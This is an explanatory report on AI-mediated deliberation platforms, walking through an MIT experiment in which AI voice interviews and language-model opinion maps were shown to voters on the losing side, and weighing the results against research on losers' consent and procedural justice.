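# AI-mediated deliberation platforms for public decisions: how sharing participants' views affects legitimacy, social cohesion and learning

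## What problem are these platforms meant to solve?

AI-mediated deliberation platforms are online systems that use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help groups think through and decide public questions. In some of the newest platforms, an AI interviews citizens about their lives and opinions, usually by voice, and other participants can listen to parts of those interviews around the time of a vote. The developers of these platforms hope that voters on the losing side will find the decision easier to accept, and that people who disagree will respect one another more and learn from what they hear.

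Suppose a resident votes for a $30 minimum wage and then learns only that the proposal failed because the majority opposed it. She doesn't know why they opposed it or whether anyone understood her view. She also doesn't know who voted no. They might be shop owners afraid of having to close, or people who thought about the question for ten seconds.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) put one group in almost exactly this position in an MIT experiment, described in *AI and Collective Decisions*. The group voted and then saw only the outcome. One member, who had not felt heard at all, complained of having "nothing to go on" and said that a percentage would have made the result more believable. Another said that "everybody was a blank table", and there was some doubt in the group about whether the other voters were real. The team interviewed only three people from this group, too few to show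 how common these reactions are, but the reactions closely match the resident's complaints.

### Losers' consent and procedural justice

The issue is losers' consent, political scientists' term for the acceptance of a decision as fair by people who wanted a different outcome. The main study is *Losers' Consent*, a 2005 book by Christopher Anderson, André Blais, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Ola Listhaug, which compares 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries using surveys from 1999 and 2000. According to a summary on the *Losers' Consent* page of PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, people who voted for losing parties supported the political system less than winners did on every dimension the book examined. Losing also reduced support more in the newer democracies, where voters had less practice at losing. The gap is not universal, though. The book description on 49th Shelf's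 *Losers Consent* page attributes losers' reactions partly to who they are and partly to the institutions under which they lose.

So the prediction is that losing lowers support, and that institutions can make the drop larger or smaller. This prediction comes from elections and may not apply as well to single decisions, because a party's voters can try again in a few years, while someone who loses a vote about a building site often can't.

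*How to be Gracious about Political Loss*, a study of good-loser messages, adds that blaming the other side for winning unfairly is easier than being a good loser. A resident who knows nothing about the other side has little reason to doubt that it won unfairly. Janssen's *Losing the vote, losing the faith*, which opens with the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, connects the problem with polarisation.

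Procedural justice theory holds that people's acceptance of a decision depends on the fairness of the process as well as the result. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research in the 1970s. They distinguished decision control, which is power over the outcome, from process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments that the decider hears. In a trial with advocates on both sides, the parties give up decision control but keep process control. Thibaut and Walker asked American students to compare ways of settling imaginary disputes, and a strong majority thought this kind of trial was the fairest (reviewed in MacCoun, 2005, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*).

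MacCoun's best example comes from New Jersey, which in the 1980s tried to unclog its courts by sending smaller car-accident claims to arbitration, a quick and informal hearing with a non-binding verdict. Officials expected to save time, but the share of private settlements fell from 92% to 45%, and cases took longer to finish. People who would otherwise have settled wanted the hearing. In surveys, they rated telling their side above winning the case or keeping costs down.

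MacCoun also reports behavioural evidence from a study of federal courts in nine states. Litigants' decisions to accept an arbitration award were more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). Because these are associations in field data, we can't fully determine whether fairness made people accept the award or whether people inclined to accept it also remembered the hearing more favourably.

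Researchers have offered two explanations for why being heard matters to people who lose anyway. Thibaut and Walker worked from the idea that people value a chance to speak because it may change the result. In their 1988 review, the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler put more weight on standing: a respectful hearing shows people that they count as members of the group, which they value even when the decision goes against them. An interview on an AI platform that cannot affect the decision should therefore do little for the losers if only influence matters, but it may help them a good deal if standing matters. MacCoun sees a danger in the second case, because authorities could offer people a pleasant hearing in place of a fair outcome.

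Most of this research concerned courts, police and employers, which people deal with in person. Tyler (1994), in *Governing amid Diversity*, tested whether its findings extend to lawmaking. In one of three studies, interviewers telephoned 502 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area and described a congressional committee considering federal aid to hospitals that allow abortions. The descriptions varied in how balanced the committee was, what opportunity people had to speak to it, and what it decided. Across the studies, Tyler found that people's judgements about whether procedures were fair affected how legitimate they considered Congress, separately from whether they agreed with its policies.

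Others doubt that the effect is large enough to be of much use. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) accept central parts of the theory but conclude that acceptance depends mainly on whether people got the outcome they wanted, and that democratic governments can achieve little by improving procedure. Both findings can be true, since a fair process might raise acceptance among losers and still leave it far below that of winners. In related work, Esaiasson and co-authors found that politicians gained more by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, provided that citizens believed the politicians had paid attention, but losers were hard to convince of this.

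### Mini-publics and the trilemma

The mini-public was the most ambitious attempt before AI to give citizens reasons for decisions and a chance to be heard. It is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lottery, who study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (Fishkin, 2019) traces the idea to ancient Athens, where from about 400 BC a randomly selected body had to approve the Assembly's proposals before they became law. Fishkin, a Stanford political scientist who designed a version called the Deliberative Poll, argues that a good sample can show what the whole population would conclude if it considered the issue in depth under good conditions.

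The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. When opinion is evenly split, a simple random sample of 500 people has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, whether it is drawn from a city or a large country. With 20 people, the margin is about 22 points.

Residents of Fort Collins, Colorado, had fought for years over a 165-acre site where a football stadium once stood. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, describes how the city council asked an assembly of 20 residents what to do with it. They spent 30 hours on the question over two weekends, with a small stipend, meals and childcare, and proposed a mixture of uses. Supporters of a single-use plan then forced a citywide vote, and the council put both plans on the ballot. The assembly's plan won 67% support and the single-use plan 45% (voters could back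 both). Lukensmeyer reads this as public trust in the deliberation. That may be right, but voters may also have simply preferred a plan that offered something to most of the rival camps.

The Fort Collins exercise was small. Fulay and colleagues put the usual ceiling for in-person deliberation at 100 to 200 participants, and an assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Everyone who doesn't take part has to take the result largely on trust, because they haven't heard the testimony or met the people they disagree with. A mini-public can therefore leave them in nearly the same position as the resident whose minimum wage proposal failed.

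Fishkin calls the underlying difficulty a trilemma. Democracies aim for political equality (each person's view counts the same), mass participation and deliberation, but institutions that secure two of these tend to lose the third. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. A general election has equality and mass participation, but a single voter among millions has little reason to study the issues. An online forum can have mass participation and deliberation, but organised interests and people with spare time may dominate it. A Deliberative Poll has equality and deliberation but leaves out nearly everybody.

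### What AI is supposed to change

Part of the problem is the labour of asking each citizen good questions and reading or listening to the answers. An AI interviewer, a language model that asks scripted questions and follows up on the replies, can talk to many people at once. Fulay and colleagues collected more than 90 interviews of about 45 minutes each in two days. That is nearly 70 hours of speech, more than any voter would listen to, so a model also has to pick out the passages relevant to a proposal and arrange them for others to explore. Earlier opinion maps could handle thousands of people, but mostly through short statements and votes on them.

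This eases the trilemma without removing it. Participants in the MIT system heard recordings but had no back-and-forth discussion or sessions with experts, both of which mini-publics normally provide. Inexpensive interviews don't guarantee equality either, since the people who agree to talk to an AI may differ from those who refuse. The designers can reasonably hope only to give many voters some of what members of an assembly get from one another.

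### Three outcomes and how to measure them

Perceived legitimacy is participants' judgement that a decision was made fairly and deserves respect. Surveys ask how strongly people agree with statements such as "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process", typically on a seven-point scale. Fulay and colleagues asked separately about trust, feeling heard, understanding how the decision was made, and willingness to abide by it. Losers' consent is perceived legitimacy among people who wanted a different outcome. A rigged vote could score well on both measures if it were presented in a friendly way, so neither establishes that a decision was actually legitimate. A survey taken minutes after a vote also cannot show whether people will comply, which Tyler distinguishes from trusting an authority and intending to comply.

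Social cohesion here means felt connection, respect and willingness to engage among participants who may disagree. The questions cover whether participants see others as rational, feel they have anything in common with them, and would like to talk to them. The answers can differ, since a participant can respect a stranger's reasons without wanting to meet that person.

Learning is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers can easily ask people whether they learned something, but this only records their impressions. Comparing people's positions before and after detects changes of mind, but misses anyone who now understands the other side and still votes the same way. A test of knowledge would be better evidence than either. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports.

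### Reading an effect size

To find out whether a platform causes any of these effects, researchers need to compare people who use it with people who don't. People who choose to listen to their opponents are probably more tolerant to begin with, so a randomised experiment assigns people to the two groups by chance. The groups then differ at the start only by luck.

Suppose 100 people are on the losing side of a vote, and 50 of them, chosen at random, hear other voters' stories. Afterwards, the listeners rate their trust in the decision at 4.6 out of 7 on average, and the rest rate it at 4.0. The size of this 0.6-point difference is judged against the standard deviation, which measures how much people's ratings usually vary. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the effect is 0.6 divided by 1.5, or 0.4 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow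 a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 means that the average listener reports more trust than about 66% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

With only 50 people in each group, chance could account for much of the difference. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from roughly 0 to 0.8. Fulay and colleagues report 90% intervals, which are narrower for the same data. An effect size measures the gap between groups, so it doesn't show where either group falls on the scale. If 4 is the midpoint, these listeners have moved from neutral to slightly trusting, and many of them may still think the decision was unfair.

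## How does an AI interview become a map of people and their stories?

The MIT system reduces each 45-minute interview to a point on a screen and at most four recorded passages. A participant who clicks on the point can hear the passages in the speaker's own voice. Language models carry out most of the steps from interview to map, so the researchers' instructions to those models largely determine what voters learn about one another.

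Ruth is an invented participant who illustrates the procedure that Fulay and colleagues used. She owns a small laundry in Ohio, has five employees and opposes a $30 minimum wage. Her answers and scores are also invented.

### The interview

Ruth signs up through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and agrees to come back about a week later to vote. She talks through her computer to "Isabella", a cartoon figure with a synthetic female voice. The script has 15 questions. Four are about her life and work, including where she grew up and who has had a big impact on her. Four are about the minimum wage, three about discrimination in hiring, and four about foreign workers. The questions on each topic cover both her opinions and what has happened to her or people she knows.

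When Ruth has been silent for more than four seconds, the software treats her answer as finished. Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model, transcribes the recording. The language model GPT-4o writes the interviewer's next line from the transcript, and a third model converts that line into speech. Speed matters because long pauses would make the exchange feel less like a conversation.

The design comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each to build AI simulations of them. Their interviewer asks every scripted question word for word. After each answer, the language model either writes a follow-up or moves on. For example, if someone answers a question about their job by saying they are a dentist, the model moves on. If someone says they enjoyed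 nature as a child in New Hampshire, it asks about particular trails or places they remember. Language models at the time handled very long inputs poorly, so the software kept short notes on each person and gave the model only those notes and the latest part of the transcript. On average, the interviewer asked about 82 follow-ups in addition to 99 scripted questions.

The fixed questions make the interviews comparable and leave the AI less room to introduce its own opinions. The follow-ups draw out accounts of particular events, which the rest of the system looks for. Suppose Ruth says that a higher minimum wage would hurt her business. The researchers' instructions for this question tell the model to find out specifically how, so it asks whether she has had to raise wages before. She replies that she went from $11 to $14 an hour in 2019 and had to stop opening on Saturdays because she couldn't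 pay for the shift.

Each question has a time limit of 30 to 60 seconds, and the follow-ups end when the limit passes or after three turns. The limits add up to eleven and a half minutes, a quarter of the interview's length, so they probably control whether the software asks another follow-up rather than cutting people off. They also show the designers' priorities, since the question about Ruth's childhood gets 30 seconds and the one about how a wage change would affect her gets 60.

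A script can still steer people. If an interviewee can't think of any drawback to a $30 minimum wage, the instructions allow the AI to suggest some, such as higher prices or fewer jobs. If a supporter agrees out of politeness, her transcript then includes an objection she might never have raised. The script also includes a question about what interviewees would do with extra pay, which may steer them toward supporting the increase.

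Other AI interviewers leave more to the model. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared five of them in interviews with 450 people on three subjects, including weight management and the use of AI at work. Each one worked from a guide and could end the interview at any time within 30 minutes. An advantage of the tighter MIT script for public decisions is that everybody answers the same main questions.

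### From transcript to scores

The software then gives another language model, GPT-4.1, Ruth's transcript and a proposal to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. The model returns an explanation of up to 100 words, a prediction of Ruth's support from 0 to 100, and a confidence score for that prediction. It predicts Ruth's support at 20, with a confidence of 85. The researchers ask for the explanation first because models tend to answer more accurately after writing out their reasoning. About 82% of the time, the predictions correctly identify whether an interviewee supports or opposes a proposal. The confidence score doesn't affect where anyone appears on the map, so the map doesn't show which predictions are less certain.

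Fulay and colleagues did not need to predict Ruth's position, since she had stated it in a survey before the interview. They chose predictions because other researchers increasingly use language models to estimate people's policy preferences, and they wanted to see how participants would react to the estimates. Predictions can also be used to score a proposal that nobody has voted on yet. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, do this in a classroom tool where students rewrite a policy and see how its predicted support changes.

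GPT-4.1 also picks two passages from Ruth's transcript that relate to the proposal. The instructions favour events in her life and effects on her family or community over statements beginning with "I think" or "I feel", and at least one passage must describe a personal experience. Her account of closing on Saturdays is a good candidate, unlike her remark that $30 an hour is absurd, even if that remark states her position more directly.

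The preference for experience comes from research on how people judge their political opponents. In one experiment in *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021), 273 people rated someone who disagreed with them about guns. Respect averaged 5.19 when the opponent's view came from a relevant personal experience, 4.40 when it came from facts, and 4.29 when it came from an unrelated misfortune, a business going bankrupt. In another experiment, respect was highest for opponents who had suffered harm themselves, lower for those whose friend or relative had suffered it, and lowest for those who had only read about it. Participants in both experiments read short descriptions of opponents, so the MIT designers had to assume the pattern would also hold for recordings of real people.

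The model seems to have made its prediction before choosing the passages, although Fulay and colleagues describe the opposite order. Their instructions for choosing passages include the model's explanation of its prediction and ask for the evidence that best supports it. If the model had wrongly given Ruth a score of 70, it would then have searched her interview for signs that she favoured the increase, and it might have found a comment that nobody in her town can live on $14 an hour. A listener would have trouble spotting the mistake because the passages would fit the score.

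Next, the model gives the two passages three scores from 0 to 100, for how far they describe experience rather than opinion, how relevant they are to the proposal, and how deep or detailed they are. Its instructions are to score low when in doubt and to reserve scores of 80 or more for specific experiences with a clear personal impact. Ruth's passages get 95 for experience, 85 for relevance and 75 for depth, which the software averages into an overall score of 85.

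Fulay and colleagues call this average "relevance", although relevance makes up only a third of it. A vivid story that has little to do with the minimum wage might score 95 for experience, 35 for relevance and 90 for depth. Its average of 73 would pass the system's threshold of 70 for recommending stories to participants. Judging by the bankruptcy example in the gun experiment, a story like that would earn the speaker little respect. A separate minimum score for relevance would screen out such stories.

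Finally, GPT-4.1 introduces Ruth. It selects one or two passages about her life and writes a biography of fewer than 50 words, followed by a summary of her experiences with wages. The biography was included because users of an earlier deliberation site wanted to know more about the people making the arguments. The model writes the summaries, but the recorded words are Ruth's own. Some other projects instead use composite stories, which are first-person narratives that an AI writes from several people's comments.

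The designers kept the original recordings partly as proof that a real person was speaking, at a time when a model can easily fabricate text. Some evidence suggests that the voice itself also matters. The Tech (2024), MIT's student newspaper, reported that synthetic speech scored lower for trust and respect in work by an MIT team. Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026), in *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, randomly assigned pairs of people who disagreed to talk or write to each other. In their first experiment, those who talked reported 0.48 standard deviations more understanding than those who wrote. Unlike people listening to Ruth's recording, however, those pairs could answer each other. Using Ruth's real voice also puts her privacy at risk, because an employee or neighbour might recognise her despite the pseudonym and cartoon avatar the map gives her.

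### Who appears on the map

Ruth's avatar now appears on the participant map. The horizontal axis shows predicted support, so her score of 20 puts her far to the left. The vertical axis shows the relevance score, so her 85 puts her near the top. A dashed line marks the average support of everyone shown.

Since participants can't hear everyone, the software features three people, one from each third of the support scale, and chooses them at random from those with a relevance score of at least 70. Many interviewees fell short of this, and some parts of the scale had very few candidates:

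| Proposal | Low support (0–33) | Middle (33–66) | High support (66–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $30 | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| Strongly prioritise domestic applicants | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Use race and gender in hiring | 17 | 9 | 8 |

Suppose Ruth is one of the five low-support candidates on the minimum wage. If the software draws from the whole pool each time, each participant has a one in five chance of hearing her and a one in 23 chance of hearing any particular strong supporter. At those odds, about 17 of the 86 people who used the map in the experiment would have heard Ruth, and about four would have heard each strong supporter. An unusual story from one of the five opponents could therefore shape many participants' view of that whole side. The pool for the middle position on domestic hiring was even smaller, with only four people.

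Fulay and colleagues considered ranking people by their support and dividing them into equal groups instead, but opinion was lopsided. Of the 38 people who qualified on the minimum wage, the 13 with the lowest support would include all five opponents and eight people from the middle of the scale. A story drawn from this group would usually come from a moderate, and many participants would never hear from a firm opponent. Fixed bands avoid this, but they give a small minority the same share of the featured stories as a large majority, which can make the two sides look equal in size. The map is supposed to correct that impression by showing how many people are on each side.

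In the experiment, though, the map did not show the true balance of opinion. The researchers wanted to study people on the losing side, so they set every decision against the participant and chose which interviewees to display to match that outcome. Participants who had voted for the minimum wage increase saw interviewees who mostly leaned against it, and vice versa.

To do this, the researchers gave each interviewee a weight. They chose weights as close to equal as possible, measured by the sum of squared differences, while bringing the weighted average of predicted support to a target. The target was 25 for a proposal that would fail and 75 for one that would pass. Without the requirement to keep the weights close to equal, the calculation could have put all the weight on people whose scores equalled the target, leaving a map with no variety.

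If three interviewees have predicted support of 20, 50 and 80, their average with equal weights is 50. To lower the average to 40, the method gives them weights of one half, one third and one sixth, so the interviewee at 80 stays in the pool but is less likely to appear. The researchers used weights like these to draw the avatars for each map. They couldn't reach their targets because the original opinions were too skewed, but the averages were on the intended side of 50. On the minimum wage, the averages were 41.1 when the proposal failed and 63.3 when it passed.

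They could have kept the same crowd and changed people's scores. They decided against this because a participant who heard Ruth describe her lost Saturdays and then saw her listed as a supporter would have stopped trusting the system. A real vote would need neither method, since the map could show everyone interviewed.

### What a participant does

When Ruth returns to vote, she sees the proposal and a notice that AI generated it from participants' interviews, although the interview script had already mentioned the $30 figure. **She votes before she sees the map or hears anyone else.** The six-point scale runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option, because the designers wanted people to commit to a side. She also writes down her reasons.

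The map then appears with her avatar highlighted in blue. She can click on it to hear the passages the system chose to represent her, which reminds her what she said and shows her what others will hear. If she thinks 20 is the wrong score, she can correct her position with a control labelled "Disagree with prediction?" The designers expected people to trust the system more if they could challenge it.

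After that, three yellow avatars mark the featured interviewees, and the system prompts her to open all three before she goes on, because otherwise she might listen only to people who agree with her. For each person, she can read the biography and listen to the recordings. She rates how connected she feels to them, guesses how they would vote, and can explain her guess. The guess is meant to make her consider the proposal from that person's position, and not just look for a rebuttal. She can also send a request to continue the conversation, and then explore the rest of the map.

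On average, participants opened about four profiles and listened to about six minutes of audio. The profile count is presumably per proposal, since there were three proposals with three featured people each.

On the last screen, Ruth sees how the majority voted and whether the proposal passed, with a brief justification. Because she voted no, she reads that the minimum wage increase has passed. She then answers survey questions about the decision. A participant who voted yes reads that the same proposal has failed, possibly just after listening to Ruth. Both repeat the process for the other two proposals, in random order.

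Ruth votes before she hears the stories, so they can't inform her vote on that proposal. In the MIT system, the stories work more like an explanation of the result, whereas in a mini-public the decision comes last. Some participants said afterwards that they would have liked to vote again. The order suited the experiment because the software could arrange for people to lose only after they had voted. A city could easily show the map before the vote, but then some votes might depend on which three people the software happened to draw.

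## Do people accept a decision they opposed after hearing those who wanted it?

In the MIT experiment, people who explored the map before learning that they had lost trusted the decision considerably more than people who saw only the result. They also seemed somewhat more willing to abide by it, but the evidence for this is weaker, and answers to one of the survey questions closest to losers' consent hardly differed between the groups.

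### How the experiment worked

Fulay and colleagues recruited 181 people living in the United States through Prolific, all with at least a year of work experience, and paid them $10 an hour. About 40% described themselves as liberal and 43% as conservative. There were four groups, which differed in whether people took the AI interview and whether they saw the map:

| | Saw the map | Did not see the map |
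|---|---|---|
| Took the AI interview | 42 | 48 |
| No interview | 44 | 47 |

This arrangement, known as a factorial design, lets researchers estimate the effects of the map, the interview and the two combined from a single experiment. The map comparison is easier to interpret than the interview comparison, because interviewed participants had come back for a second session a week later, while the others were new recruits. People who come back may be more committed to begin with.

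Everyone voted on the same three proposals, about the minimum wage, domestic hiring, and the use of race and gender in hiring. After each vote, people without the map went straight to a page showing the majority's decision.

The page always showed the result the participant had voted against, because people examine the fairness of a process most closely when they lose. A real count would also have put most participants on the winning side, leaving fewer than half of an already small sample to study. The losers on each proposal would all have held the same opinion, so the effects of losing would have been hard to separate from the effects of, for example, opposing a higher minimum wage. The fixed results avoided this problem by making both supporters and opponents lose.

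Because of the deception, each participant lost all three votes, which may feel worse than a single defeat and can look suspicious. One person in the group with both the interview and the map wondered whether the vote percentages were real, and only hearing their own recording reassured them.

The bigger problem with the trust ratings is that the researchers had made up the majorities, so participants who trusted the votes were trusting something that had not happened. By raising that trust, the map increased confidence in a decision that didn't deserve it, and a dishonest government could presumably use it the same way. MacCoun had a similar worry about pleasant hearings.

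### What the map changed

The team measured each outcome with several questions, put the answers on a common scale and averaged them. They then estimated the effects with this equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁(AI) + β₂(Viz) + β₃(AI × Viz) + controls

Y is a participant's score. AI equals 1 for someone who took the interview and 0 otherwise, and Viz is coded the same way for the map. The controls include age, income, political orientation and the person's initial views on the proposals. Because of the β₃ term, β₂ is the effect of the map on people who were not interviewed. The effect on interviewed people is β₂ + β₃, which for trust is only 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 minus 0.53).

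These are the β₂ estimates for the four legitimacy outcomes:

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | 90% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of decisions | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 | below .001 |
| Trust | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 | below .001 |
| Willingness to adhere | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 | .06 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 | .06 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the map had no effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average map user trusted the decision more than about 76% of the comparison group, and was more willing to adhere to it than about 63%.

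All four intervals exclude zero, but the more usual 95% intervals would include it for willingness to adhere (about −0.02 to 0.70) and feeling heard (about −0.01 to 0.59). Fulay and colleagues also tested the map's effect on 18 outcomes and highlighted results with a p-value below 0.1. If the map had no effect on any outcome, about two would be expected to pass that threshold by chance. The results for trust and understanding would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested, but the other two would not.

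The individual questions are more informative than the averages. The effects below are in points, mostly on seven-point scales. The q-value is a p-value adjusted for the number of questions about the same outcome.

| Statement | Effect of the map (points) | q-value |
|---|---|---|
| I trust the legitimacy of the votes | 1.47 | below .001 |
| The votes were well-informed | 1.24 | .003 |
| I understood how the decisions were made | 1.11 | .003 |
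| My input was valuable | 0.98 | .02 |
| I would abide by these specific decisions | 0.88 | .10 |
| I would see decisions I disagreed with as legitimately created | 0.69 | .12 |
| I would still respect decisions I disagreed with | 0.60 | .12 |
| I would still adhere to decisions I disagreed with | 0.14 | .70 |
| I felt heard | 0.11 | .70 |

The most important result in the table is that the map seems to have increased people's trust in the votes a good deal (1.47) but their intention to adhere to an unwelcome decision very little (0.14). A person can believe that a vote was honest and still not intend to go along with it.

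This reading doesn't easily explain why willingness to "abide by" the specific decisions rose by 0.88 points, since every participant had lost all of those decisions too. The two statements describe nearly the same commitment. Perhaps the words "even if I disagreed" remind people of what they would give up by complying. Chance may also account for part of the gap, since the 90% intervals (0.26 to 1.49 and −0.44 to 0.72) overlap. After the adjustment, none of the questions about adherence gives a clear result on its own.

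The result for feeling heard is also weaker than it appears. Participants who saw the map were more likely to think their input was valuable, but hardly more likely to agree that they "felt heard". The interview had a much larger effect on agreement with that statement. Answers to the three questions in this group also weren't very consistent with each other (a reliability of 0.55, where 1 is perfect), so their average doesn't measure any single thing well.

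The gain in understanding needs the same caution as the gain in trust. Map users agreed more strongly that they understood how the decisions were made, but none of them knew that the researchers had fixed the results, so their answers measure only how well they felt they understood.

### Did the stories do it, or would any explanation have worked?

People without the map learned almost nothing about why they had lost. People with it got the spread of opinion, the life stories, the voices and the guessing exercise, and spent several more minutes on each proposal. Any of these might have raised trust, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the features' effects.

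Several participants suggested in follow-up interviews that a simple count would have helped. For those who saw the map without being interviewed, trust came mainly from seeing where others stood. One of them said that "usually you don't get to see, you only know the outcome", but believed the map showed how people had voted, when it showed a model's estimates of their support. Among people without the map, one wanted to know "who said yes, who said no", and others asked for tallies and counterarguments.

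The records of what people did on the map also suggest that the stories contributed little to the gain in legitimacy. Exploring more profiles and listening to more audio made little difference to most outcomes. The exceptions Fulay and colleagues report for audio are feeling connected to others and believing that one's own views had changed. This evidence is weak because participants chose how much to listen, and nearly all of them may have heard enough for the stories to work. Still, if voices were the main reason for the extra trust, people who heard more of them would probably trust the decision more.

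However, telling losers only how many people were on the winning side may not achieve much. *S.I. 11 Worded answer scale*, an appendix to a survey experiment in the Norwegian Citizen Panel, gives results for people who lost a policy decision. Those who learned that a slight majority had won rated the decision 0.03 points less reasonable than those who saw no margin, a difference well within chance. A narrow defeat may be a special case, since it also reminds losers how close they came. The Norwegian respondents were also reading about one decision, so they had less reason than the MIT participants to doubt that other voters existed.

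My guess would be the wrong tool here; a further group in the experiment would settle it.

Its members would see the true count and a short written summary of each side's reasons, but no profiles or recordings. If they trusted the result as much as map users did, a city could gain the same trust without interviewing anyone. If they trusted it less, the difference would show what the voices and life stories add. More generally, it remains unclear why involving citizens makes decisions seem fairer, as Vuk and Heimann (2026) note in *Unpacking the Mechanisms*. Proposed explanations include transparency, inclusiveness, influence and representativeness.

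### What the losers wanted

The two lead researchers interviewed 22 participants over Zoom for 20 to 30 minutes each. The interviewees were volunteers, so their answers can suggest explanations but can't show how common a reaction was.

Some participants accepted the majority's decision automatically. One called it "fair it is what it is", and another said, "I'm a rule follower". People with this attitude probably need little persuading from any platform. Others thought the size of the majority was irrelevant. One participant, who had given an interview and seen the map, objected that "because the majority of people supported this" was "not a reason", since it didn't show whether the policy would be good for business. So hearing individual voters explain themselves had not justified the decision to this participant. Another asked for "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass".

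This suggests a gap in the design, because the map shows why particular people hold their views, but nobody uses those views to argue for the result. A shop owner's story about closing on Saturdays explains her vote, but not why her losses should count for more than a cleaner's unpaid rent. A mini-public usually tries to answer such questions in its recommendations.

Participants also wanted something to do after losing. Several asked to vote again or to revise the proposals, and one suggested checkboxes for the parts of a proposal people wanted to keep. A member of the group with neither interview nor map said that she had to respect the result but could still oppose it: "Can I protest it? Can I write letters? Yes." According to *It's Not Over When It's Over?* (de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2022), researchers have paid less attention to what happens after a decision than to the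 arrangements that lead up to it.

One interviewee said they would feel heard if the decision went their way, but not if it didn't: "When it went my way... they must have listened." Nobody's vote had prevailed in the experiment, so the interviewee was presumably describing how they expected to react. The main objection to procedural justice theory is similar, that people judge whether they were heard by the result.

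### Fair procedure against a favourable outcome

Because the MIT experiment had no winners, it cannot show how much losing lowers people's acceptance of a decision, or how much of that drop the map reverses. Suppose that, without the map, winners rate their acceptance at 5.5 out of 7 and losers rate theirs at 4.0. If the map raises losers to 4.6, it reverses 40% of the 1.5-point drop. But if it also raises winners by 0.6 points, the gap between the two sides stays the same.

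Esaiasson and colleagues measured both effects in 27 Swedish experiments. In the vignette experiments, people read about an imaginary decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. They gave their own preference, then learned who had made the decision and what it was. The researchers randomized both details. In the field experiments, high school classes received an average of $290 and had to either donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. The researchers varied how each class decided.

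The team traced two routes to acceptance. A procedure can make a decision seem fairer, and people may accept it more readily for that reason. Getting the preferred outcome can also make the procedure seem fairer, but in addition it raises acceptance directly. One experiment, with 312 adults recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station, compared a referendum on religious symbols with a decision by expert administrators. On scales running from 0 to 1, the results were:

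- The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and a full-scale increase in perceived fairness went with 0.378 more acceptance. Multiplying these gives a gain of 0.108 through fairness. After a tiny negative direct effect, the total was 0.097.
- Getting the preferred outcome raised perceived fairness by 0.196, which gives 0.074 more acceptance by the same multiplication. The direct effect added 0.323, for a total of 0.397.

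Letting citizens decide raised acceptance by about a tenth of the scale, while getting the decision they wanted raised it by four tenths. Across the 27 experiments, the median effect was 0.04 for the procedure and 0.34 for the outcome, and the outcome had the larger effect in every experiment. A further experiment used a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults and a current controversy, whether towns should be able to ban begging. Getting the decision they wanted raised acceptance by 0.416. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the council raised it by 0.024, which was not statistically significant.

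The two steps in the procedural route help explain the MIT results. Even a large improvement in how fair a process seems has a smaller effect on acceptance, because acceptance also depends on other things. In one of the Swedish school experiments, some classes could discuss the options before an expert decided what to do with the money, and others couldn't. The discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015. The MIT map likewise affected trust about twice as much as willingness to adhere.

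The map's effects on the five adherence questions average about 0.6 points, or a tenth of the distance from 1 to 7. Converted roughly to the Swedish scale, that is more than the median effect of the procedural changes in Sweden, and a bit less than a third of the median effect of winning. The countries, issues and questions differ, and the MIT estimate is so imprecise that the real figure could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Even if the estimate and the comparison are right, most of the effect of losing would remain.

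Outcomes seem to matter in much the same way when an AI makes the decision. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, told 329 participants that either a lecturer or an AI had allocated university course topics, although the process was the same in both cases. Participants' perceptions depended on whether they liked the topic they got, not on who had supposedly assigned it.

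Imagined decisions may, however, exaggerate how much losing reduces acceptance. When Swedish students only imagined the choice between charity and a party, the outcome changed acceptance by a little over 0.5. When their own class really had the money, it changed acceptance by 0.11 to 0.36. The imagined versions had only about 60 students each, and most of the real classes had discussed the choice for about 20 minutes, which may have made losing easier to accept. Still, the difference is a reason to be careful with experiments whose decisions aren't binding. The MIT participants were asked about adhering to a federal minimum wage that didn't exist, so their answers are guesses about their own behaviour.

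### Compared with what?

Werner and Marien (2020) argue in *Process vs. Outcome?* that this comparison sets the wrong standard, because no procedure is likely to make losers as content as winners. A government considering involving citizens needs to know whether losers would find that process fairer than its current one, in which elected representatives decide. Across 12 Dutch and Swedish experiments with 5,352 people, participants rated the participatory process as fairer every time, including when the outcome went against them.

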